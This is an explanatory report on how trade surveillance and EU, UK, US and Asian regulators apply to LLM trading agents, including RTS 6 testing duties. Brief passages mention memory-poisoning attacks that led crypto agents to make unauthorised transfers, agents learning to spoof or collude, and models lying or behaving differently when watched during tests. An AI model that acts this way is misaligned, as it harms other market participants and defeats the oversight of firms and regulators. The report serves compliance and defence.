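# Market surveillance and LLM trading agents: detecting, tracing and proving misconduct

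## How trade surveillance works and what an LLM trading agent is

Trade surveillance means checking orders and trades, mostly after they happen, for signs of market abuse, chiefly insider trading and price manipulation. Trading firms, brokers, exchanges and public authorities each do part of it. The main European statute is the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), which the European Union adopted in 2014 and the United Kingdom kept in its own law after leaving the EU. The United States relies on its securities and commodities statutes and on the rules of bodies such as FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

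An LLM trading agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads information, decides on trades and sends orders through software tools, with little or no human approval of each order. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to use and for whose account it trades. The model provider is the company that trains or serves the model. An investigator who finds a suspicious order can normally question the trader who sent it or read the code that generated it. With an LLM agent, however, the deployer may not have known about the order, and the model contains no trading rule that an investigator could read.

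### The path of an order

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets authority (AFM), divides a trade into pre-trade, execution and post-trade phases. Suppose a fund manager decides to sell 500 shares. The research and the decision belong to the pre-trade phase and leave traces in notes, emails and chat messages. The manager's firm sends the order to a broker. Both firms may apply pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. The broker passes the order to a trading venue, which enters it in the order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders ranked by price and then by time of arrival. When a buyer's price meets the seller's, the venue matches the two orders. Settlement, the exchange of shares for cash, normally follows two business days later in the EU and the UK and one day later in the United States.

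| Who watches | What they see | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own orders at every broker, and the research and messages behind them | Who stands behind the other orders in the market |
| Broker | The client's identity, account history and every order sent through that broker | The client's orders at other brokers and, as a rule, the client's reasons |
| Venue | Every order, change and cancellation in its own book, from all members | Orders on other venues, and anyone's reasons |
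| Regulator | Completed trades across firms and venues, order data from the venues, and reports of suspicion | The reasons, until it opens an inquiry and demands them |

European venues also keep codes for the client and for the person or algorithm behind each order, but nobody outside the trading firm routinely receives the reason for the trade. The AFM describes the post-trade phase as when supervisors reconstruct what happened, when and why, and it expects the "why" to become harder to answer. Adaptive models draw on many data feeds at once, and their behaviour can drift even when the code stays the same.

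### The conduct that surveillance looks for

Insider trading is illegal trading on inside information, which is precise, non-public information that would be likely to move a price if published. The equivalent US term is material non-public information. In the standard case, an employee reads a draft takeover offer and buys shares in the target. Under MAR, the offence is called insider dealing and also includes cancelling or amending an earlier order because of inside information.

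Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others see false demand or supply. For example, if the highest bid for a share is €10.00, a trader who wants to sell 500 shares could sell them at once for €5,000. Instead, the trader offers them at €10.02 and then enters a large buy order just below the highest bid, where it is unlikely to trade.

| Moment | Buy orders in the book | Sell orders in the book |
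|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 at €10.00; 300 at €9.99 | 500 at €10.02 (the trader's); 300 at €10.03 |
| After the false order | 500 at €10.00; 5,300 at €9.99 | 500 at €10.02 (the trader's); 300 at €10.03 |
| After the sale and the cancellation | 500 at €10.00; 300 at €9.99 | 300 at €10.03 |

At the start, the order book holds 800 shares on each side. The trader's false order for 5,000 raises the buying side to 5,800. Another participant expects the price to rise and pays €10.02, and the trader then cancels the false order. The trader's sale brings in €5,010. The gain is only €10, but software can repeat the manoeuvre hundreds of times a day.

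The completed sale looks ordinary, and only the order records show the false order for 5,000 shares, which never traded. If the trader sends the real order through one broker and the false one through another, neither broker sees both orders, but the venue does. If the orders go to different venues, each venue sees only one of them. Investigators also have to rule out innocent cancellations, because market makers, the firms that continuously quote prices to buyers and sellers, cancel many orders whenever the price moves.

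Layering is spoofing with several false orders at successive prices, such as the example's 1,000 shares at each of five prices from €9.99 down to €9.95. In a wash trade, the same person is both buyer and seller, so the trade looks like market activity although ownership has not changed. A self-match occurs when two orders from one owner trade against each other in the order book. It can be accidental, for instance when two algorithms at one firm trade the same share independently, but it is a wash trade if someone arranges it to simulate activity.

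### From alert to investigation

Article 16 of MAR, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), requires venue operators to maintain systems for preventing and detecting abuse. They must report suspicious orders as well as trades, including cancellations and modifications, so the duty covers spoofing. Anyone who professionally arranges or executes transactions must also detect suspicious orders and trades, and notify the authority without delay once there is a reasonable suspicion. HSF Kramer's *Suspicious transaction and order reporting* (2016) explains that this group includes fund managers and firms that trade on their own account, such as energy traders, as well as brokers. A trading house that runs its own agent must therefore monitor it. A private customer has no such duty, which falls only on the customer's broker.

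The process begins with software that raises an alert when trading matches a set pattern. A pattern for spoofing might be a large order that an account cancels within seconds of trading on the opposite side. The firm chooses the thresholds for alerts, which affect the number of false alarms. In Finland, FIN-FSA's *Reporting obligation concerning the prevention and detection of market abuse* calls for continuous monitoring of all orders received and transmitted and all trades executed, systems that produce alerts, and an audit at least once a year.

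An analyst then reviews the alert, because EU rules require an appropriate level of human analysis. The analyst compares the orders with the state of the order book, the account's history and news at the time, and may read the trader's messages. Delegated Regulation 2016/957 requires trading venues to be able to replay the order book for this purpose. A firm may outsource the monitoring but remains legally responsible for it. Analysts close many alerts after this review and record why.

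If suspicion remains, the firm files a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) on a common EU template. The version published by the Norwegian supervisor, Finanstilsynet, has fields for the instrument, the suspected person and that person's relationship with the reporting firm, so it presupposes that there is somebody to name. The firm must not tell the suspect about the report. EU firms report to a national authority and British firms to the Financial Conduct Authority.

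The nearest US counterpart is the suspicious activity report, which a broker files with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, generally within 30 days of detecting a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. The report grew out of money-laundering law and covers other crimes as well as market abuse. FINRA and the exchanges also run surveillance across the market and refer cases to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission polices futures.

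A report of either kind is only a lead. Investigators combine it with trade and order data from other firms, demand documents and communications, and interview the people involved. If an LLM agent sent the order, they would also want its decision record, meaning the stored inputs, model version, outputs and tool calls that let them reconstruct why it made the trade.

### How an LLM trading agent arrives at an order

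The retail broker Robinhood, for example, opened its platform to customers' agents in May 2026. A customer links a model such as Claude or ChatGPT to the broker through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model use outside services. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives examples of instructions the customer might then type, such as to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day, or to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain.

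That instruction goes into the model's context, which is all the text the model can use at a given moment. The context also holds standing instructions from the agent's developer, the conversation so far and any notes saved from earlier sessions. For the supply-chain portfolio, the agent's software fetches articles and company filings and adds their text to the context.

The model acts through tool calls. It writes a tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context as text. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available at an early stage, when agents could trade only shares. The agent could call `get_portfolio` to check available cash, `get_equity_quotes` to get current prices, and `review_equity_order` to simulate an order and receive warnings. It could then send the order with `place_equity_order` or withdraw one already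 sent with `cancel_equity_order`. After each result, the model runs again on the longer text and produces either another call or a final answer.

The broker's order system receives only the share to trade, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and perhaps a price. When the agent runs on an outside platform, the broker can log its tool calls, but logging them does not give the broker the instruction the agent received, the articles it read or the notes it saved.

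Research systems can be more elaborate. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of more than fifty studies, describes agents with layered memory and groups of agents that take the roles of different analysts and debate a trade. Fu advises builders to keep research separate from order routing and to log prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls for audit.

In a fixed-rule algorithm, a programmer has written down the conditions for each order. An instruction to buy after every 2% fall could be a few lines of code, which a compliance officer could read and test. When an LLM agent chooses little-known companies based on news reports, there is no such code for the choice. The same request can lead it to make different purchases on different days, or even on repeated runs with the same material.

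A reinforcement-learning trader has no written rule either, but learns by trial and error from a numerical reward such as profit. The AFM warns that such a system may learn to spoof without anyone intending it, by finding that buy orders push up the price at which it can sell. An LLM agent need not have learned by trading. It works from a general model and a goal in ordinary language, and new text can change its behaviour without retraining. That text can come from someone other than the deployer. The AFM cites research in which attackers planted instructions in the stored memory of crypto-trading agents, after which the agents could make unauthorised transfers. Inside information can also reach an agent as text, in a forwarded email or a draft announcement. The categories can overlap, since a firm may train a language model further on trading results or use one to write fixed-rule code.

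### Three deployments and their extent in late 2026

In the first deployment, a bank, fund or trading firm runs its own agent. The AFM found in April 2026 that autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread and that AI in trading typically remained subject to approvals designed by people. By November, nearly half of the firms in a survey had generative AI in production, but with limited autonomy, according to Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*. A firm can have generative AI in production without letting it place orders. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported the same month that institutional traders thought autonomous desks were far off, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in saying this, but their view is consistent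 with the AFM's finding.

Growth was much faster in the second deployment, where a customer's agent trades through a broker. In July 2026, Meredith Mazzilli reported in The Information that Robinhood had more than 70,000 agent accounts, equal to about 0.25% of its 27.7 million customers. Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had such accounts by late September. It was then introducing agents inside its own app. Users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models for these agents (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

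Agent accounts held just over $250 million in October, out of almost $400 billion on the whole platform, according to a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is only about 0.06%, or roughly $1,700 for each customer in the September count. These figures overstate autonomous trading. A Robinhood executive told The Information that customers mostly used the accounts for experiments and that some seemed to use them mainly for research. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for the newer in-app agents, shows that approval of each trade is on by default. A customer who switches it off has an LLM trading agent in the full sense, and the broker's rules for such accounts then matter much more.

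In the third deployment, the agent trades without a broker. It holds the cryptographic keys to a blockchain wallet and signs its own transactions, in crypto-assets or on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The AFM observes that brokers and venue access controls prevent agents from trading directly in conventional markets. An agent with its own keys can use a decentralised exchange, a trading program on a blockchain, where there may be no firm that knows who deployed the agent or has a duty to report.

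It is unclear how many agents trade this way. Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, reports that the exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have introduced agent features. An agent working through an exchange account is closer to Robinhood's arrangement, though. Alex Svanevik, head of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, told Ang that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028 but that the turning point had not yet come. Ang also cites the research lab Transluce, which found that AI agents had repeatedly tried to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September 2026, but every attempt failed.

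## What regulators have said about AI agents that trade

Most of the binding rules on trading firms are older than LLM trading agents. MAR and MiFID II, the EU directive that governs investment firms and trading venues, both date from 2014. Authorities can enforce such rules against a firm whatever software it uses. In recent years they have also published guidance, speeches and exploratory studies specifically about AI. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets its rules. It does not create a new offence, but a firm that ignores it takes a risk. Speeches and exploratory studies create no duties, although they may indicate how the rules will change.

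### The Dutch study

The AFM can penalise Dutch firms for breaches of MAR, but it offered its April 2026 study as a starting point for debate rather than as definitive findings. The study's firmest conclusion is that market participants remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology. For investment firms, this restates existing law. The AFM notes that ESMA, the EU's markets authority, has already told firms using AI that they remain fully responsible for meeting their MiFID II obligations. ESMA then published a briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026.

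The AFM wants new measures for AI agents. It argues that supervisors should define clear accountability standards and regulate any unauthorised trading environments before firms deploy agents at scale. Control over an agent may be divided, its owner may be hard to trace, and it may create further agents. As a starting point, the AFM would hold responsible those who "design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from the agent's activities". If a trading firm builds and runs its own agent, most of these roles fall to the firm. If a retail customer connects a commercial model to a broker, the list could include the customer, the model provider and perhaps the broker, and it does not rank them. The AFM also proposes that every agent have a named sponsor, which would narrow down who is responsible.

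The study also identifies places where current law may not reach:

- Someone might plant false information in the data that trading models read, without placing a single order. The AFM thinks that the catch-all wording in Article 12 of MAR, "any other behaviour", may need reinterpretation to cover this.
- Agents might trade directly with one another outside existing venues. Their arrangement could then count as a trading venue under MiFID II and need authorisation.
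- General-purpose chatbots give investment recommendations, but MAR's disclosure duties for recommendations apply to identifiable persons, and MiFID II regulates advice from authorised firms.

The AFM calls for continuing human oversight to check that models serve their intended purpose and that bad data has not misdirected them. It does not ask for a person to approve each order. Firms with well-governed models could expect predictable, proportionate supervision, while firms with opaque models could expect closer scrutiny.

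### The Bank of England and the FCA

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices market abuse, while the Bank of England looks after financial stability. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee can make formal recommendations to the FCA, but speeches by its members are not formal recommendations.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, gave an early speech on the subject, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), which examined two ways trading firms' use of AI might threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he was concerned that "deep trading agents", which their own traders might not fully understand, could amplify shocks or collude in ways that evade detection. He also warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025 he told Parliament's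 Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He said that if the Bank found a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms and then to regulators.

The Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter that Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April. She wrote that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations, and working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading. A particular concern was herding, in which many traders make the same move at once.

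Breeden went further at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, accepted that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but said that this could change quickly. If agents respond in the same way to the same prompts or triggers, they could make a market under stress more volatile. She then questioned the legal framework itself:

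> Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents

In the same passage, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient. But Breeden's wording was tentative, and she announced no rule.

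Most of the possible remedies she raised would apply to the whole market. The Bank was running experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The institutions could also use this work to explore whether agents' objectives might include public policy goals, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop all trading if faulty models cause a collapse.

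*AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched. It adds that regulators need a human to be responsible for the model. A firm can meet that demand by naming the person who answers for an agent, even if that person never sees most of its orders.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page as "Principals and Agents". He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). He had already raised collusion and volatility in his 2024 speech, but by November 2026 there was more experience with agents of all kinds. The Bank of England's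 *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks after the speech, refers to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them. The report carries more weight than either speech because it gives the collective view of the Financial Policy Committee. The committee also considered what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

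The FCA has put more emphasis on its existing rules. In September 2025 it said it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on existing frameworks, including the regime that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's business. In June its chief executive acknowledged in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation. He responded by rethinking how the FCA works, with more attention to competition, collaboration and system-wide risks. In October he said the pace of technological change had magnified volatility, concentration and market abuse risks, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026).

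### The United States

FINRA's supervision rule requires each brokerage firm to maintain a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. In a June 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI.

FINRA discussed AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025, which describes risks and practices for firms to consider but creates no new requirements. It warned that an agent might act without human validation, or go beyond what its user intended and authorised. Long chains of reasoning could make an agent's actions hard to trace, and a badly designed reward could lead it to make decisions that harm investors or markets. A general-purpose agent might also lack the knowledge needed for securities work. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, track its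 decisions and restrict its actions. It also suggested they consider where to put a human in the loop, which leaves each firm to decide which actions need approval. FINRA discussed agents again in a January 2026 post, which is also not a rule.

These documents address brokerage firms and the tools they use. Robinhood raised a different case when it opened to outside agents in May 2026, because there the customer chooses the agent. In June, House Democrats wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about AI agents in trading. Such a letter can press the SEC to explain itself, but it cannot impose a duty on brokers or force the SEC to write a rule.

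In July 2023 the SEC proposed a technology-specific rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest arising from predictive data analytics, a term broad enough to include many AI tools. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, partly because she thought the proposal abandoned technological neutrality. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. The general prohibitions on fraud and manipulation remained, as did the requirement that brokers control the risks of giving customers access to the market.

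The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has also relied on existing law. In December 2024 its staff issued a non-binding advisory reminding exchanges, brokers and other regulated entities that their obligations apply whether they deploy AI themselves or through an outside supplier. Neither the advisory nor the FINRA report settles what duties a customer has to the market when the customer's own agent misbehaves.

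### International guidance and two Asian approaches

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is a body of the world's securities regulators and cannot bind firms. In guidance published in September 2021, it asked national regulators to require that firms put designated senior managers in charge of AI and machine learning, and that firms continuously test and monitor their algorithms. In March 2025 IOSCO published a consultation report on the uses and risks of AI in capital markets, leaving possible recommendations to a later phase. The 2021 guidance predates LLM agents, but its emphasis on a responsible manager applies to them reasonably well.

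Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued guidance on language models in a November 2024 circular. It makes senior management responsible for a licensed firm's use of these models, including those bought from a third party. It treats investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk uses, and says a human should review the model's output before it reaches the client. This is one of the clearest calls for human review by any securities regulator, but it covers output meant for clients, not each order an agent sends.

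India has gone furthest towards rules for the technology itself. In February 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, including tools supplied by others. A separate SEBI circular that month, on retail customers' algorithms, requires orders from an algorithm to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. It also distinguishes algorithms whose logic the user can see and replicate from "black box" algorithms. A provider of black box algorithms must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register an algorithm again if its logic changes.

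SEBI wrote these conditions with conventional algorithms in mind. An LLM agent would seem to fall into the black-box category, but it is unclear what counts as a change to its logic. A model provider may update its model without telling the broker, and a customer can change the agent's strategy with a new instruction. Few agents could operate lawfully if either change required a fresh registration, but if neither did, registration would reveal little about how the agent trades.

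### Where the authorities agree and differ

| Authority | Are existing rules enough? | Who answers for the agent? | Must a human approve each trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM | Largely for firms' accountability, but the reach of MAR and market infrastructure need review | Those who design, deploy, operate, supervise or benefit from it | No, but people must oversee the models |
| Bank of England | Perhaps not, in Breeden's view | A human responsible for the model | No, since this is unrealistic for every action |
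| FCA | Yes, in its 2025 position | The firm and its senior managers | No general requirement |
| FINRA | Yes, with guidance on agents | The brokerage firm, for agents it uses | The firm decides where approval is needed |
| SEC | It withdrew its 2023 proposal for special rules | Whoever owes the duty under general law | No general requirement |
| CFTC staff | Yes, in the 2024 advisory | The regulated entity, even if a supplier provides the AI | No requirement in the advisory |
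| IOSCO | It issued guidance on AI for national regulators | Designated senior managers | No, but firms should monitor continuously |
| Hong Kong | Supplemented by guidance on language models | The licensed firm and its senior management | No, but a human should review advice |
| India | No, so SEBI added specific rules | The regulated firm that uses the tool | No, but algorithms need registration |

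The authorities agree most on responsibility, and none accepts that a regulated firm can blame the model. They have said much less about private customers, who have no compliance department or senior manager. Judging by Robinhood's figures, these customers' agents already far outnumber those of institutions.

LLM agents also differ less from ordinary trading algorithms on human approval than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Ordinary algorithms have long sent orders that nobody approves individually, and MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading with limited or no human intervention. A rule requiring approval of every order from an LLM agent would treat it more strictly than a faster algorithm that can do more damage in a minute. The rule might also achieve little, because a person who must approve hundreds of orders a day will probably stop reading them. Approval makes more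 sense for a customer who places a few orders a week, or for unusual actions such as a very large trade.

### The case for technology-neutral rules and the case against

A technology-neutral rule prohibits or requires conduct regardless of the tool used. Its main advantage is that a firm cannot escape it by changing software. Spoofing harms other traders in the same way whether a person, a fixed program or a language model places the orders, and separate rules would give firms a reason to argue about which one covered their system.

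Rules tied to a technology also become outdated quickly. Breeden cites estimates that the length of software task AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months by 2024. EU legislation usually takes years to negotiate and apply. A law drafted for the chatbots of 2023 might not have usefully covered agents that call tools and place orders. Institutional firms still make little use of autonomous agents, so legislators who acted now would have few cases of abuse to learn from.

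Critics can still object that a general duty gives a firm too little guidance. A requirement for "reasonable" supervision does not specify how often a firm should test an agent whose model has changed, or what evidence would satisfy an inspector. The Treasury Committee made a similar complaint in January 2026, when it asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how its existing rules apply to AI and what it expects of senior managers. This objection is a stronger reason to clarify guidance than to pass new law.

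Herding is harder to deal with this way, because every firm may obey its own rules while the market becomes unstable. The AFM cites an example from April 2025, when an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, before the White House denied the story. A trader could have bought on that news without breaking any rule. The episode shows how fast a false report can move prices, but it is weak evidence about LLM agents, since people and older news-reading algorithms were trading too.

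Defenders of neutral rules can point to circuit breakers, which exchanges already use to halt trading after a sharp move, whatever the cause. These halts stop everyone, including investors whose orders might have steadied the price. To halt only the faulty agents, an authority would need the legal power to do so and a way to identify their orders.

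## Applying the European algorithmic-trading rules to an LLM agent

Trading firms in the EU must already be able to stop their own algorithms and tell which one sent an order. Both duties fall under the algorithmic-trading rules of Article 17 of MiFID II, which requires firms to keep their trading systems resilient, subject to suitable limits and protected against use for market abuse. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), now numbered 2017/589, sets out the details. Neither text specifically addresses AI. RTS 6 works best for programs whose behaviour changes only when somebody changes the code or the settings, whereas an LLM agent's behaviour can change without either.

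### Which agents the rules cover

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

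The rules cover trading with "limited or no human intervention". ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) includes orders that a trader approves one by one if software chose the price or the quantity. In ESMA's view, an order falls outside the rules only if a human determines every parameter. The purpose of the rules supports this reading, since a wrong quantity can disturb a market even if a trader approved it. The wording supports it less well, because the phrase about human intervention excludes very little if even a careful review of each order counts as limited. The briefing is non-binding and a court could disagree with it, but national supervisors will probably follow it.

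| What the agent does | Example | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|
| Only suggests | It reports that a share looks cheap, and a trader works out the order and enters it by hand | No |
| Drafts orders for approval | It fills in an order for 500 shares at €10.00, and a trader clicks to send it | Yes, on ESMA's reading |
| Trades alone | It sends the order itself | Yes |
| Picks an execution algorithm | A manager decides to sell 500,000 shares, and the agent chooses the program that will sell them | Yes, ESMA lists this choice |

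An agent that suggests trades differs little from one that drafts orders. ESMA exempts software that only informs a trader of an opportunity, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. But if the agent recommends 500 shares at €10.00 and the trader copies both numbers into an order form, the software has in substance set the price and quantity, even though the trader formally made the decision. A desk whose traders accept nearly every figure unchanged would struggle to show that they determine the parameters themselves.

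In the last case, the execution program might spread the sale over the day in line with trading volume, or show the market only a small part of the order at a time. Either method affects the timing and size of the orders that reach the venue. A router that only picks the venue affects neither and stays outside the rules. If one investment firm runs the agent and another runs the execution program, both can have duties under RTS 6.

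Algorithms that only make investment decisions are also partially exempt from testing if people execute the resulting orders by non-automated means. An agent could qualify if a dealer telephones its orders to a broker, but probably not if the dealer's click sends the orders electronically to a venue.

The rules apply to investment firms, banks that provide investment services and some other members of trading venues. A private customer who connects an agent to a broker is not covered, although a firm that offers direct electronic access must control its clients' orders. Under MiFID II's general requirements, a firm outside the definition must still guard against erroneous orders.

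Once the rules apply to an agent, the firm must decide what counts as "the algorithm". ESMA describes an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, and says it must be testable and controllable. In a conventional system this is the program, but an LLM agent's orders result from the combination of its model, standing instructions, memory and tools. ESMA also wants each trading strategy to have a defined objective, so that supervisors can trace disorderly trading to the strategy responsible. It warns firms against grouping many strategies together or claiming to have thousands.

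An agent can switch from looking for underpriced assets to trading on news within a single session. To handle this, a firm could register each combination of model version, instructions, tools and permitted markets as one algorithm with a stated objective. Trading outside that objective would then count as a fault.

### How well firms comply with conventional algorithms

In 2024, after a 2022 flash crash (a sudden plunge in prices) in Nordic markets, ESMA and national supervisors examined investment firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but they often implemented and governed them differently, and not always robustly. ESMA's briefing gives no figures for how many firms fell short.

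The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, requested further data and met the firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and most understood their obligations well. The weaknesses were mainly in documentation, testing and the technical knowledge of compliance staff. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and required two of them to formally attest to their progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

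Ten specialist firms are a small and probably favourable sample, since algorithms are their whole business. Larger institutions have had problems too. In November 2026, the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after finding failures that had led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*). A firm that adopts an LLM agent may therefore be adding it to controls that already have gaps.

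### Governance, understanding and outsourcing: Articles 1 to 4

Article 1 requires clear lines of accountability and a procedure for approving each algorithm and its updates. It also requires a separation between trading desks and supporting functions, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. For an LLM agent, a firm can meet the first two requirements by naming an owner and an approver. The separation has to extend to software permissions, so an agent that can place orders should not be able to edit the trading log or raise its own limits.

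Article 2 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate, and to be in continuous contact with colleagues who know them in technical detail. With an LLM agent, those colleagues can describe the software around the model but usually cannot explain how the model's billions of numerical weights turn a news article into an order. Even the model provider's engineers can explain this only in part.

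In a 2024 survey of AI in UK financial services, 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it only partly, especially where they used third-party models. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) repeats these figures. They are based on firms' own assessments and cover all uses of AI, including customer service and fraud checks.

ESMA infers from Article 2 that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It does not define an adequate explanation. The easiest explanation to give, which any competent firm can provide, describes the system's model version, instructions, data sources, tools and limits.

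Explaining a particular order is harder. The firm can ask the model why it bought a share, but the answer, however fluent, may have little to do with what led to the purchase. Rerunning the decision with an input removed gives better evidence. Suppose the agent bought a share after reading five articles. The firm reruns the decision 50 times with all five articles and 50 times with one of them removed. If the agent buys in 45 of the runs with the article and in only 6 of the runs without it, the article clearly affected the decision. The firm needs the saved inputs and the same model version to run this test, and the result applies only to the article it removed.

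Article 2 requires a general understanding, so a description of the system, backed by experiments of this kind, should satisfy it. A complete account of the model's inner workings would go well beyond the text. If ESMA did intend to require one, no firm could lawfully trade with a large language model.

Article 3 requires firms to have enough staff with the skills to manage their algorithms, and to give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge the traders. For LLM agents, those skills include knowing how planted text can redirect a model. Firms must also give staff who submit orders training on market abuse. They have no matching duty to instruct an agent that submits orders, so they have to cover market abuse when they test the agent.

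Under Article 4, a firm remains fully responsible when it buys or outsources software, and it must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet that responsibility. ESMA expects the firm to have access to the supplier's testing documents and to be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Suspension is easy, because the firm can disconnect the agent from its order system. Getting documentation is harder, because providers of commercial models disclose little about how they trained them.

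If a firm lacks direct control over a third-party system, ESMA accepts a contract in which the supplier commits to legal compliance. This suits a vendor of trading software, but a model provider sells the same service to customers in every industry and has little reason to guarantee compliance with a trading regulation. The firm could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers. It would then control the version, but still would not know exactly what the model had learned in training. Some firms in the FCA's review already had a poor technical understanding of how suppliers had developed their third-party algorithms, even though those were conventional programs.

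### Testing a system whose outputs vary: Articles 5 to 8

Article 5 requires a firm to have a method, before deployment, for testing that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows each venue's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. Article 6 adds conformance testing, which checks that the system exchanges orders and data with the venue correctly. LLM agents should pass these tests easily, because conventional software formats and transmits their orders.

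Article 7 requires a testing environment separate from live trading. A firm can test a program that reacts to prices by replaying market data from a past crisis, as some firms in the FCA's review did. To test an LLM agent, it also needs to supply the news, filings and messages of the day. If the agent's model was trained on text written after the crisis, that text may have included how prices recovered, so a good result in the replay proves little. A live web search during the test would also bring in today's articles. Invented crises avoid both problems, but a model may recognise them as artificial and, as Breeden warned of AI models in general, behave differently when watched.

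Article 5 prohibits unintended behaviour, so variation in the outputs is not in itself a breach. An agent can buy different shares on two runs and behave as intended on both. The firm therefore has to write down what it intends in terms it can check, for example that the agent must never trade a share on the firm's restricted list or place an order merely to help a trade on the opposite side. The firm then runs each scenario many times and counts the violations.

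If an agent completes n independent runs without a violation, the firm can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs the bound is 0.3%, so an agent that makes 400 decisions a day could still commit more than one violation a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 decisions would take about 30,000 clean runs.

These figures hold only if the test cases resemble live trading. A forwarded email containing inside information might reach the agent once a year, so a random sample of trading days would probably miss it, and the firm has to construct such cases itself. Setting the model to always pick its most probable output makes repeated runs more alike, but the firm still needs varied tests because a slightly different headline can lead to a different order.

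The FCA's review found that conduct was a weak point, as some firms concentrated on whether an algorithm worked and left market abuse mainly to surveillance after the trade. That is riskier with an LLM agent, which has no trading code for a compliance officer to read, so testing is the main chance to find abusive behaviour before it reaches the market. Firms that used third-party algorithms also relied on the supplier's simulations. For an LLM agent, the model provider's general safety tests are a poor substitute for the firm's own, because they will not cover the firm's instructions and tools.

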